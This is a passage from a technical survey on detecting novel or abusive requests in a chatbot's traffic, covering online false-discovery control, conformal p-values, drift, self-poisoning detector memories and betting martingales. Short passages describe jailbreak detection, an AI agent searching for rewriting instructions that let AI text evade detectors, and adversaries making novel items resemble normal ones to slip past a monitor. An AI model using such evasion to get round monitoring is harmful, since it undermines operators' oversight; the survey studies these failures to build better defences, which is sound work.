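The size of the calibration sample also matters. The method uses a plain empirical p-value, which is the fraction of calibration scores that exceed the item's score and can be zero. In a window of 100 with a BH level of 10%, a lone alarm needs a p-value of at most 0.001. With 999 calibration items, a nominal item meets this threshold only if it outscores all of them, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 calibration items, it can also meet the threshold by ranking second, so the one extra item nearly doubles the probability, to 2 in 1,001. As with a fixed batch, the FDR in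 a window is exactly the BH level times the nominal share if the number of calibration items is one less than a multiple of m/α′. The table gives the smallest such number for an overall target of 10%.

| π | α′ for m = 100 | Calibration items | α′ for m = 1,000 | Calibration items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.3% | 1,899 | 9.2% | 10,899 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9,999 | 5.3% | 18,999 |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 90,999 | 1.0% | 99,999 |

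For the chatbot, about 91,000 calibration items are enough, however long the stream runs. This is far more practical than LOND, which needs 16 million after a minute and a half.

In return, the operator has to know π. The formula for α′ also amounts to assuming that the detector finds every novelty. With a window of one item, the formula reduces to a fixed threshold of πα/(1 + π − α), which is one in 90,000 for the chatbot. That threshold gives about 11 false alarms a day alongside 100 novelties. If the operator believed π was 0.1% when it was actually 0.01%, the threshold would be ten times as high, and 111 of 211 alarms would be false even with a perfect detector.

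An underestimate of π, by contrast, only makes the monitor stricter, so it is safe to use the two samples even though they provide only a lower bound on π. The 0.008% from the chatbot's own detector is especially suitable because it counts only the novelties that the detector finds. With this value, the formula allows about nine false alarms a day alongside 80 true ones, if recall stays at 80% at the stricter threshold.

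Krönert and colleagues also show how to estimate α′ from historical data when the operator does not know π, but they caution that the assumptions behind the formula are hard to check. In practice, the calibration sample usually moves along with the stream, so successive samples overlap. Their proof does not cover this case, but in their simulations the amount of overlap did not significantly affect the FDR.

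The proof requires novelties to arrive independently and at a constant rate. If they do, and are as rare as the chatbot's, a window of 100 that contains one novelty almost never contains a second, so the window has little advantage over a fixed threshold. The window is more useful when novelties cluster, because several small p-values close together raise the BH cutoff, but the guarantee does not cover that case.

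*Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (Krönert, Hattab and Celisse, 2024) adapts the method to streams whose normal behaviour changes abruptly. Its detector re-evaluates recent decisions as more data arrive, because it may detect a change only after some delay. This works for alarms that go to a reviewer, but an operator can't take back a reply that the user has already read.

### E-values for dependent streams

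Requests to a chatbot are rarely independent. A news event prompts thousands of similar questions, and the detector compares all of them with the same calibration sample. Rebjock and colleagues handle short-range dependence by delaying the reward for each alarm until enough items have passed that the new p-value no longer depends on the one that triggered the alarm. If the dependence has no known limit, LOND can still control the FDR, but only if it divides the threshold for item t by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t. The divisor is about 7.5 at the 1,000th item and 14.4 at the millionth.

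*Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) shows that e-values make this penalty unnecessary. Its rule, e-LOND, uses the same thresholds as LOND and flags item t if the item's e-value is at least 1/α_t.

The proof resembles the one for e-BH. A nominal item i that the monitor flags after D earlier alarms adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false share. Its e-value E_i is at least 1/α_i, so this contribution is at most α_iE_i/(D + 1), which equals αγ_iE_i and averages at most αγ_i. The weights γ_i add up to at most 1, so the false share averages at most α, whether or not the e-values are independent.

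In simulations with 1,000 tests each, e-LOND found more true effects than LOND with the divisor. It also overtook a version of LORD that ignores alarms from related tests once each test depended on roughly the previous 150 to 250 tests.

These simulations favoured e-values because each test used up to 200 observations, which let strong evidence build up, whereas a request is a single observation. An e-value computed from a request's rank among n calibration items can't exceed n + 1, because e-values must average at most 1 on nominal items and a nominal item ranks first with probability 1/(n + 1). At the 1,000th request, e-LOND would need an e-value of more than 16 million, and therefore as many calibration items as LOND. An operator could accumulate evidence over many messages by testing accounts instead of requests, but would have to wait for those messages.

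Xu and Ramdas also tried conformal scores on a stream of drug candidates, looking for those that bind to an HIV protein, with a target of 50%. e-LOND found the fewest of any method because each candidate's e-value was either zero or a fixed amount that usually fell just short of the threshold. A randomised version, Ue-LOND, found the most. It draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item and lowers the required e-value to U/α_t, so an item with half the e-value otherwise required has a 50% chance of triggering an alarm. The FDR guarantee still holds, but the monitor may flag one of two identical requests and pass the other.

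### Feeding reviewers' verdicts back into the budget

Reviewers who check alarms find out which ones are false, but the rules described so far don't use this information. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to restore part of the budget. LORD counts every item's threshold against the budget because any item might be nominal. Once a reviewer confirms that an item is novel, it can't have been a false alarm, so the method returns that item's threshold to the budget and spreads the amount over later items. The method allows for verdicts that arrive late, or only for items that the monitor flagged.

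This helps more when novelties are more common. If 60% of items are novel and reviewers check everything, the monitor recovers about 60% of the error budget it has used. If it has used 0.0001 on each of 1,000 requests and only one is novel, it recovers 0.0001 out of a total of 0.1. When reviewers see only flagged items, the version built on SAFFRON gains nothing, because flagged items have small p-values and SAFFRON deducts nothing from the budget for them.

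Lu and colleagues tested their methods on four real data sets, each with a stream of 1,000 items and a target of 30%. The methods had to pick out items of a certain kind, such as people with diabetes, and the true label became available after every decision. The table shows the percentage of these items that each method found.

| Task (share of items sought) | LOND | LORD++ | SAFFRON | Feedback with LORD++ | Feedback with SAFFRON |
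|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates (69%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 30.8 | 18.1 |
| Diabetes (50%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 16.3 | 12.1 |
| High incomes (25%) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 15.1 |
| Noisy aerofoils (60%) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 13.6 | 68.4 | 49.9 |

The measured FDR of the feedback methods was between 12% and 23%, well within the target. Refunds explain only part of their lead, because these methods also used the verdicts to choose the best of three classifiers at each step, whereas LORD++ and SAFFRON used one picked at random. LOND and LORD++ found almost nothing even when at least half the items were of the kind sought. Such items would be far rarer for a monitor looking for one request in 10,000.

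In separate simulations, delaying the verdicts by 100 items reduced the benefit without removing it. When neighbouring items were strongly correlated, the FDR of the basic feedback methods rose above the target, and versions designed for such dependence brought it back down.

Verdicts can also remove the dependence between the conformal p-values of nominal items. Lu and colleagues add each item to the calibration sample once its label shows that it is nominal. The rank of a new nominal item among all earlier ones carries no information about how those earlier items ranked when they arrived, so the nominal p-values are independent. This requires an immediate verdict on every item, flagged or not, which nobody could supply for a million requests a day. Even then, the p-values of novel items can depend on those of nominal ones. To prove error control, the researchers had to design a "safe" version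 in which only confirmed false alarms raise later thresholds, and the proof covers the mFDR rather than the FDR. The table lists the more aggressive versions, which stayed within the target in tests but have no such proof for conformal p-values.

*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) also relies on learning the truth after each decision, but aims to limit the probability that the current alarm is false, given everything that came before. In an illustration with 20 CIFAR-10 images, its method raised eight alarms, one of them false, while LORD++, SAFFRON and a version of LORD with feedback raised none. Twenty images are too few to show how the method would perform on a long stream.

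### Letting the score learn from the stream

LOND, LORD, SAFFRON and e-LOND take p-values or e-values as input rather than training a detector. These values can come from any score, including one learned from unlabelled traffic. For example, the operator can train a classifier to distinguish trusted requests from those in last week's logs, then compute p-values using a calibration set of trusted requests held out from training. A nominal request that arrives next week is then exchangeable with the calibration requests, because the classifier was trained on neither.

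Unlike AdaDetect's, the guarantee therefore extends to future items, as long as nominal traffic keeps the same distribution. It covers false alarms but not missed novelties.

The operator can train a new classifier on newer logs and keep the same calibration sample, provided that the training uses only the raw requests. If it also uses the monitor's past alarms, the calibration scores have influenced the new classifier through those alarms while the next request has not, so the two are no longer exchangeable. Zheng and Jin (2026) describe the general difficulty in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules*. Proofs for batches rely on being able to reorder the data without changing the outcome, but in a stream each decision can depend on the order of the earlier items. They restore validity by comparing the data only with reorderings that would have led to the same decision.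 However, their method provides reliable prediction ranges for selected items and does not set alarm thresholds. A simpler solution for a monitor is to use a fresh calibration sample whenever alarms or verdicts have entered the training, although this requires more trusted items.

A procedure can use verdicts to choose the score without a fresh sample if it treats the current item and the calibration items alike. Lu and colleagues choose among their three classifiers this way. They rank recently confirmed novelties against a pool of the calibration items and the current item, then pick the classifier that gives those novelties the smallest p-values, with more weight on the latest ones. Their mFDR guarantee for the safe version still holds after this choice.

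The same symmetry would let a monitor run AdaDetect on a stream by retraining the classifier for every new request, but one request among so many would hardly change it. Training on past logs and calibrating on held-out trusted items takes much less compute and should rank the requests almost as well.

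## Updating the detector as the stream changes

A detector trained on past logs and calibrated on held-out trusted requests limits false alarms only while nominal traffic keeps the same distribution. A chatbot's nominal traffic changes with school terms, news events and new product features, so the operator has to update the detector. Unlabelled data can show that traffic has changed, but not whether the change is harmless.

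### Drift and novelty can look the same

Suppose a threshold flags 1,000 of a million nominal requests a day, and one day the count rises to 1,100. The extra 100 requests may be novel, or ordinary users may have started to write slightly stranger requests. Balachandran (2026) proves in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* that no method can always tell these cases apart without labels. The proof uses two streams with exactly the same overall distribution of scores. In one, a fraction π of items are novelties, whose scores follow the same distribution as those of the top-scoring nominal items. The other contains no novelties, but its nominal scores have drifted upwards. A method without labels therefore has to treat the two streams alike.

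If the method keeps the false positive rate at or below α in the drifting stream, its recall in the stream with novelties is at most

α / (π + α(1 − π)).

The limit is 91% when α is 0.1% and π is 0.01%, because the threshold has to rise until it flags only 1,000 of the 1,100 requests. The limit falls to 44% at a false positive rate of one in 12,500, which the chatbot needs for half its alarms to be correct. Real novelties may be easier to separate from drift than those in the proof, but the operator can't confirm this from the unlabelled data.

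Classifiers trained on trusted and unlabelled data can be very good at finding harmless changes. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) aimed to detect covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same. Their trusted sample came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their unlabelled sample mixed ImageNet photographs with shifted images of the same kinds of object. The shifted images were paintings, blurred photographs, AI-generated images, and photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

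Standard PU losses struggle here because the two classes overlap. If both are equally common, no classifier can have an error rate below ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. When TV is small, noise can swamp the difference that the loss has to measure. Gabetni and colleagues' method, S-PUNA, instead labels the unlabelled images gradually:

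1. Represent each image by the output of an intermediate layer of a pretrained network.
2. Label the few unlabelled images nearest to the trusted ones as nominal and the few farthest away as shifted.
3. Compare each remaining image's average distance to its nearest neighbours in the two sets, and add the clearest cases to each set.
4. Repeat until the spectral entropy of the shifted set falls. This quantity is −Σλ_i log λ_i, where λ_i is the share of the set's variance along its i-th principal direction.
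5. Train a classifier on the resulting labels.

A fall in entropy is meant to show that nominal images have begun to enter the shifted set. The paper's lemma that slight contamination always lowers the entropy can't hold in general. If the shifted images vary mostly along one direction and the nominal images are offset from them in another, adding a few nominal images spreads the variance more evenly and raises the entropy.

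The method still worked well in the experiments. The table gives the average AUC on the ImageNet tests, alongside two earlier PU methods.

| Share of unlabelled images that were shifted | S-PUNA | LaGAM | Dist-PU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.916 | 0.851 | 0.710 |
| 25% | 0.958 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.982 | 0.898 | 0.906 |
| 75% | 0.955 | 0.909 | 0.922 |

This result is a concern for monitoring because the shifted images showed familiar objects, and a detector that separated them this well would raise an alarm for nearly all of them.

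Scores based on a network's confidence do not solve the problem either. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, applied severe noise, blur and similar damage to both familiar and novel images. They tried every threshold on two confidence scores. Even the best threshold, which they needed the true labels to find, correctly sorted only 60% to 76% of images into familiar and novel, depending on the data set.

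### Assumptions that separate drift from novelty

The operator can distinguish new kinds of items from changes in known ones by assuming that the known kinds change only in how common they are. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies this case. The trusted sample is sorted into classes, such as request topics. Each class may become more or less common, and a new class may appear, but the distribution of items within each known class stays the same.

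This assumption can correct the error in the recipe example. Recipes there grew from 2% to 3% of nominal traffic, which, with π at 1%, raised their ratio to 1.49 and made them look novel. If the operator gives each trusted recipe a weight of 1.5, the ratio returns to 0.99.

To choose the weights, the operator has to estimate each class's share of current traffic. Garg and colleagues prove that the data determine these shares if each known class has some items that resemble neither novelties nor the other known classes. Their method, PULSE, trains a classifier on the trusted classes and estimates the shares with a version of Best-Bin Estimation. It resamples the trusted data to match the estimated shares, then runs the discard-and-retrain loop on the resampled data and the traffic.

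In the experiments, between 22% and 64% of the unlabelled data were novel. The table gives the accuracy over known and novel classes together, in per cent. The brackets give the error in π, in percentage points.

| Data set | Plain trusted-vs-unlabelled classifier | Separate PU problem for each class | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4 (33.1) | 83.6 (3.6) | 86.1 (0.8) |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.8 (4.6) | 36.3 (29.8) | 63.4 (7.8) |
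| Newsgroup posts | 50.9 (17.6) | 52.1 (37.3) | 62.2 (6.1) |

Solving separate PU problems works badly when there are many classes because the errors in the estimates add up. PULSE was the most accurate on all seven data sets, although the plain classifier estimated π better on CIFAR-100.

The weights must be much more precise when novelties are rare. At the chatbot's π, a 0.5% error in the recipes' weight is enough to make them look just as novel. The chatbot receives about 20,000 recipe requests a day, and chance alone changes that count by about 0.7%.

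A looser assumption allows nominal traffic to shift in other ways as long as it keeps some property. Wald and Saria, for example, require that rare nominal events stay fairly rare. But the resulting bound on missed novelties is weak when π is small.

Fresh trusted data remove the need to assume anything about the drift. Ten thousand reviewed requests, sampled at random from this week's traffic, are enough to reset a threshold at a false positive rate of 0.1%, although only about ten of them will score above it. Retraining the classifier to find rare novelties requires far more reviewed requests.

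### One update cycle

An operator who updates the detector every week might proceed as follows:

1. Take a window of recent logs and process it exactly like the trusted sample.
2. Bring the trusted sample up to date, either with newly reviewed requests or by reweighting its classes.
3. Re-estimate π from the two samples. A sudden jump may be due to drift that step 2 missed, so reviewers should look at the requests behind it.
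4. Retrain the classifier on the trusted sample and the window.
5. Reset the threshold on trusted items that the classifier has not trained on, with the same weights as in step 2.
6. Apply the new detector to later requests and send the alarms to reviewers.

Reviewers will find that many of the requests that raised alarms are harmless, and the operator can add these to the training data. Adding them to the calibration sample would be a mistake, because they all scored above the old threshold. High scores would then look more common among nominal requests than they are, so the new threshold would be too high.

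A longer window reduces chance error but makes the average lag further behind the current share. Suppose recipes' share of traffic grows each day by 0.1% of its value. An average over w days then lags behind the current share by about 0.05w%, while the chance error is about 0.7%/√w. The combined error is smallest with a window of about five days, but even then it is about 0.4%, close to the 0.5% that would make recipes look strongly novel. If the share changes faster, the best window is shorter and the remaining error is larger.

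Short windows also contain few novelties. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) runs an established method, MINAS, with a window of 1,000 items and treats a novel share of 5% as an extreme case, which is typical of research on data streams. Only about one in ten windows of that length would contain any of the chatbot's novel requests. A longer window contains more of them but dilutes a burst that lasts only a day.

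Novelties that persist can come to count as normal. Suppose the operator uses the previous 30 days of unreviewed traffic as the trusted sample, and a new abuse appears at a constant rate. After three days, it is ten times as common in current traffic as in the trusted sample. After 15 days, it is twice as common, and after 30 days the classifier can no longer detect it. A novelty that grows slowly may never stand out. The operator wants harmless novelties, such as homework, to be absorbed in this way. For abuse, someone has to act on the alarms in the first days, and reviewers should pass confirmed examples to a separate filter for known abuse.

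The operator could try to keep the trusted sample clean by adding only requests that the detector classifies as nominal. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) proposes a similar approach for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Its detector retrains on its own labels because human labels are costly. This risks training the detector on its own mistakes.

### Detectors that corrupt their own memory

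Some detectors update after every batch by storing items from the stream with labels the detectors assigned. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a detector in *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs*. It keeps one cache of images that look nominal and another of images that look novel, and uses both to refine its score. The paper reports better detection than earlier methods on ImageNet.

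Balachandran studies when such a memory corrupts itself. A detector might store the most novel-looking tenth of each batch and give high scores to anything that resembles the stored items. Even a batch with no novelties would then add nominal items to the memory. Similar nominal items then score higher, so the detector is more likely to store them too.

Let ρ be the impurity of the store, meaning the fraction of stored items that are there by mistake, and let q(ρ) be the expected fraction of mistakes among new additions. If a batch adds k items and brings the store to n, the impurity changes by

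(k/n)(q(ρ) − ρ)

plus random noise. It therefore rises when new additions are less pure than the store and falls when they are purer. Balachandran proves that it settles where q(ρ) = ρ, assuming that q depends only on the current impurity and that the number of additions does not depend on what is in the batch.

The simplest case is q(ρ) = a + bρ, capped at 1. Here a is the rate of mistakes with a clean store, and b measures how strongly old mistakes cause new ones, like the reproduction number of a disease. If b is below 1, the impurity settles at a/(1 − b), or at 100% if that is smaller. With a at 5%, it settles at 10% for b = 0.5, 50% for b = 0.9 and 100% for b = 0.95. If b is 1 or more, the store eventually contains only mistakes, however small a is. If q is S-shaped instead, impurity can jump suddenly as conditions change and stay high after they return to normal, but the experiments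 did not test this.

The experiments covered 96 combinations of data sets and pretrained networks for images, text and documents. Novelties made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of each stream and arrived either at random or in bursts. In bursty streams with 10% novelties or fewer, more than 90% of the samples in the store of supposed novelties ended up being nominal, and the detector's AUC fell by an average of 0.163 compared with a version that never updated. A repeat with new random seeds gave a drop of 0.114. Storing a larger fraction of each batch made the damage worse.

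A straight line fitted q(ρ) almost perfectly, with a = 0.048 and b = 0.947 over all the data. Balachandran describes the outcome as complete poisoning, although these values give an impurity of about 91%. The separate fits for each π are more informative. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| π | a | b | Predicted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
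| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

Feedback matters most when novelties are common. At π = 1%, the store fills with nominal items mainly because the rule has to add something from every batch. The chatbot would receive about one novel request per 156 batches of 64 requests. If the detector stored seven requests from each batch, it would add more than 1,000 nominal requests for every novel one, even if it ranked the requests perfectly.

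Balachandran also defines a critical contamination rate, the lowest π at which the predicted impurity reaches 50%. The predicted rate was within a factor of about three of the observed rate in all 96 settings. This is a weak test, because the observed rate was around 1%, the lowest of the four rates tested.

Detectors that store nominal-looking items have the opposite problem, since novelties can enter the store and make similar novelties look normal. This did less harm, lowering AUC by 0.026 on average, and at π = 1% the store contained almost no novelties.

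Balachandran proposes a gate called WARDEN to break the feedback. It selects items to store using only a fixed score and a fixed trusted sample, so earlier mistakes cannot affect what it stores later. It converts each item's conformal p-value into an e-value and applies the e-BH rule to each batch. The proof bounds the number of nominal items that enter by mistake, provided nominal traffic is exchangeable with the trusted sample. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the novel items and knows how the detector works. In the main experiments, impurity never exceeded 11.1%.

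An adversary can still evade detection by making novel items resemble nominal ones. In a test that made them increasingly similar, the false positive rate stayed within its target, but recall fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

The gate is also too strict for rare novelties. With the paper's settings of 1,500 trusted items and batches of 64, no e-value can exceed about 72, and e-BH stores nothing unless at least nine items in a batch reach that value. The chatbot's store would therefore almost always stay empty. This may not matter much, because the store did not improve detection even when it was clean. Using part of the false-alarm allowance for comparisons with the store reduced recall by a median of 11 percentage points. A frozen score was the better choice for the fixed pretrained features in these tests.

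### Resetting the threshold from unlabelled traffic

A frozen score still needs a current threshold. In Balachandran's tests, thresholds set on the original nominal data for a 10% false positive rate flagged 19.4% of later nominal items. A procedure called CDC, for "certified decontaminated calibration", resets the threshold without labels:

1. Compute conformal p-values for a window of recent traffic against the old trusted sample. About half of nominal p-values should be above 0.5, so estimate π as one minus twice the share of the window's p-values above 0.5. Add a margin for chance to get an upper estimate, π_up.
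2. Set the threshold so that it flags at most a fraction α(1 − π_up) of the window, less a second margin.
3. Apply the threshold to the next batch, then move the window forward.

The nominal items above the threshold are only some of the items above it, so (1 − π) times the false positive rate is at most α(1 − π_up). If π_up is at least π, the false positive rate is therefore at most α, whatever scores the novelties have.

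The difficulty is making sure that π_up is high enough. If nominal scores have drifted upwards, fewer p-values exceed 0.5 and the estimate of π is too high, which is safe. Novelties that look ordinary have p-values above 0.5 and lower the estimate. The guarantee requires drift to raise the estimate at least as much as these novelties lower it, and unlabelled data cannot show whether it does.

The operator can avoid this assumption by choosing a fixed upper limit for π. For the chatbot, assuming that at most 1% of requests are novel would reduce the permitted alarms by only 1%. The second margin is a bigger problem. It is about √(ln(2/η)/2n) for a window of n items, where η is the allowed risk of error. At η = 5% and α = 0.1%, the rule cannot flag anything until the window contains more than 1.8 million requests, whereas a margin designed for rare events would need far fewer.

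CDC kept the false positive rate below the 10% target in all 1,695 test runs that Balachandran reports, with an average of 4.2%. Its median recall was 67% of what a threshold set with labelled nominal data achieved. But in these runs the old threshold had a false positive rate of at least 12%, so nominal scores had drifted in the direction that makes the estimate safe. The proof also assumes that items in the window are independent. CDC also worked in bursty streams, but guaranteeing this would require a correction so large that the rule would usually flag nothing.

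### AI-written text as the generators change

Retraining on unlabelled data can work well for detecting AI-written text when conditions are favourable. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) treat human writing as the trusted class and text from new or disguised language models as the novelty. They apply the discard-and-retrain loop to DistilBERT, a small language model, using unlabelled text from the period under test. Most tests used single sentences from scientific abstracts, together with AI rewrites of those abstracts. The test sets contained equal amounts of human and AI text.

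The first experiment simulated a contest between detectors and people trying to evade them. An AI agent searched for rewriting instructions that would make AI text pass as human. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 96% of ordinary AI-written abstracts but only 27% of the rewritten ones. The PU detector, retrained on unlabelled text that included the new rewrites, caught 93.3%. After three rounds, the PU detector caught 99%, compared with 49.2% for a conventional detector trained on labelled examples from earlier rounds. Access to the new text was essential because the agent could also evade a PU detector that had not yet been trained on it.

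New language models caused similar failures without any attempt at evasion. A conventional detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of text from another model, gpt-oss-120b. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram classified only 34% of the abstracts it generated as wholly or partly AI-written, though Pangram's new version in May did much better. PU detectors retrained on unlabelled text from each new model did about as well as conventional detectors trained on labelled text from that model.

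Human writing also drifts, and this is harder to handle because AI may have written some of the text produced since 2022. Ren and colleagues simulated this drift with older abstracts. A conventional detector trained on text from 2010 correctly classified 85.9% of human sentences from that year as human, but only 73.4% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating the share of AI text gave an estimate of 15.1% for human sentences written in 2020, when the true share was close to zero.

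To deal with this drift, they swapped the classes. They generated AI versions of each year's abstracts, used these as the trusted class, and treated human writing as the changing part of the unlabelled mixture. The PU detector then passed an almost constant share of human sentences (90.2% in 2010 and 89.8% in 2020), but it was worse at catching AI text.

These results depend on advantages that a monitor for unknown novelties lacks. The swap works because anyone can generate more AI text, but the chatbot's operator cannot generate examples of an abuse nobody has seen. In the evasion and new-model experiments, the human text did not drift, so any difference from the trusted sample came from AI text. AI text is also fairly uniform, which helps the classifier find a pattern. Even with these advantages, the figures for the last round of the evasion experiment imply that the PU detector wrongly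 flagged about 10% of human sentences, a hundred times the chatbot's false positive rate.

### Weighted conformal p-values

If the operator knows how nominal traffic has shifted, they can correct the p-values directly. Let w(x) be the density of current nominal traffic at x divided by the density of the trusted data. An item with score s and weight w then has the p-value

p = (w + total weight of calibration items that score at least s) / (w + total weight of all calibration items).

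When all weights equal 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. If recipes have grown from 2% to 3% of nominal traffic, each calibration recipe gets a weight of 1.5 and every other item gets about 0.99. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that a weighted p-value is valid only if the weights are correct and the calibration sample covers the kinds of item that now occur. If the sample contains no homework requests, no weights can account for them.

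Large shifts make the p-values coarse. Suppose one of 999 calibration items belongs to a kind that has grown from 0.1% to 5% of nominal traffic. That item and any new request of the same kind each have a weight of 50. Even if the new request scores higher than every calibration item, its p-value is about 50/1,049, or 4.8%, which is far too large to trigger an alarm.

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, measure this loss by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the 999 items have an effective sample size of about 293. Multiplying the item's own weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1 allows smaller p-values, but then the alarm depends partly on that random number. Hennhöfer and Preisach instead fit a smooth curve to the weighted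 calibration scores. This restored detections in their tests but gave up an exact guarantee for finite samples.

Weighted p-values can also lack the positive dependence that the usual proof of the BH rule requires. Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès designed a selection rule that controls the false discovery rate without this dependence in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023). *Almost Controlled* (2026) examines whether the plain BH rule still controls that rate.

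In practice, the operator usually has to estimate the weights, and novelties in the traffic can then make the correction counterproductive. The standard approach trains a classifier to separate calibration items from current traffic and converts its output into a density ratio. The same ratio also serves as a novelty score, so the correction treats novelty as drift and gives more novel requests larger weights, which makes them harder to flag. At π = 1%, a request 5,000 times likelier under P1 than under P0 gets a weight of about 51. With 999 calibration items, its p-value cannot fall below about 4.9%.

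Hennhöfer and Preisach limit extreme weights by replacing the top 5% with the 95th-percentile value. If novelties are rare, this removes most of their excess weight. It can also remove the correction for any nominal kind that makes up less than 5% of the data, such as the recipes. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) notes that results vary greatly from sample to sample without a limit on the weights.

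Estimating the weights adds a further source of error because the estimates usually depend partly on the calibration items, which makes the weights and the scores dependent. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that simulations which resample the data measure the resulting uncertainty correctly only if they recompute the weights for each resample.

It is safer to estimate the weights from a few coarse features that novelties are unlikely to affect much, such as the language of a request or the product it came through. A new abuse that makes up 0.01% of traffic hardly changes the overall share of Spanish requests, so it cannot cause its own requests to be weighted heavily. But the correction then covers only drift in those features. *WATCH* (2025) uses the weighted p-values to test whether the weights still fit, since a run of extreme values suggests that the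 weights are wrong or that traffic has changed in some other way.

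## Testing whether a stream has started to contain novelties

The detectors described so far decide which items to flag. An operator may also want to know whether anything new has begun to appear, for instance to decide when reviewers should look through the logs. This can be easier than deciding which items to flag, because many slightly suspicious items can together provide strong evidence.

The fixed-sample test for a novel share π above 0 keeps false alarms at the chosen rate only if the operator runs it once. If the operator runs it every day on that day's data alone, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after 14 days and 99% after 90. Repeatedly testing all the data so far also inflates the error, as Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*.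 The operator could divide a total false-alarm allowance of 5% among the days, but each day's test would still leave out the data from earlier days.

### Betting on p-values

Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, accumulate evidence over the whole stream. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each request arrives, the bettor chooses a nonnegative function f whose average over the interval [0, 1] is 1. A request with conformal p-value p then multiplies the bettor's wealth by f(p).

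As long as the stream is nominal and the p-values are independent and uniform, every bet is fair. The expected wealth after the next request equals the current wealth, so the wealth process is a martingale. To bet on novelties, the bettor chooses an f that is large for small p-values, so novelties make the wealth grow.

The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. Ville's inequality (Jean Ville, 1939) limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α in a nominal stream to at most α. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. Stopping cannot make a fair game profitable, so the average final wealth is at most 1. If more than 5% of nominal streams reached 20, those streams alone would push the average above 1. The bound covers all times at once, so the operator can check the wealth after every request indefinitely.

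### How long an alarm takes

Suppose novelties start to make up 0.1% of traffic, and all of them score in the top 0.1% of nominal scores. The share of requests with p-values of 0.001 or less then rises from 0.1% to 0.1999%. The best bet is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which is 1.999 for these requests and 0.999 for all others. Each high-scoring request nearly doubles the wealth, and every other request costs 0.1% of it. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

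0.001999 × ln 1.999 + 0.998001 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.000386

per request. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution of p-values differs from the old one. The wealth has to grow by ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 7,800 requests. Only about eight of them are novel. The chatbot receives that many requests in 11 minutes, although the delay varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 7,000 requests.

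A weaker score lengthens the delay considerably. The table keeps novelties at 0.1% of traffic and uses the best bet for each case.

| Where the novelties score | Requests before an alarm | Novel requests among them |
|---|---|---|
| All in the top 0.1% | 7,800 | 8 |
| Half in the top 0.1%, half like nominal requests | 28,000 | 28 |
| All in the top 1% | 62,000 | 62 |
| All in the top 10% | 670,000 | 670 |

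Rarer novelties also delay the alarm. At the chatbot's π of 0.01%, with all novelties in the top 0.1%, an alarm takes about 620,000 requests, or 15 hours.

These figures are idealised. They assume that the wealth lands exactly on 20, but it usually jumps past, which adds about 600 requests to the first delay. They also assume that the operator knows in advance how common the novelties will be and how they will score. An operator who doesn't know this can divide the initial wealth among several bets. With ten bets, the best one has to multiply its share by 200 instead of 20, which takes about 6,000 more requests. Finally, the figures assume that betting starts exactly when the novelties do and that the operator knows the nominal distribution of scores. Relaxing either of these last two assumptions can change the result far more.

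### When the novelties start late

Before any novelties appear, the bet in the example loses money. The logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.000307 per request. If novelties start after a day of a million requests, the bettor needs almost 800,000 more requests to win back the losses. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the detection delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the time before novelties appear.

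The solution is to divide the initial wealth among many bettors, one starting at each request. Each bettor keeps its share in cash until it starts, so it loses nothing on the quiet requests before then. The shares add up to 1, so the game as a whole is still fair and Ville's inequality still applies.

Late starters must have small shares, but this delays their alarms surprisingly little. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) give the bettor who starts at request s a share of about 0.69/(s ln² s). A bettor who starts after a million quiet requests has a share of about four billionths and, with the bet from the example, would raise an alarm after about 58,000 more requests. One who starts after a quiet year would need about 75,000. Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that some growth in this delay with the logarithm of the quiet period is unavoidable for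 any method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

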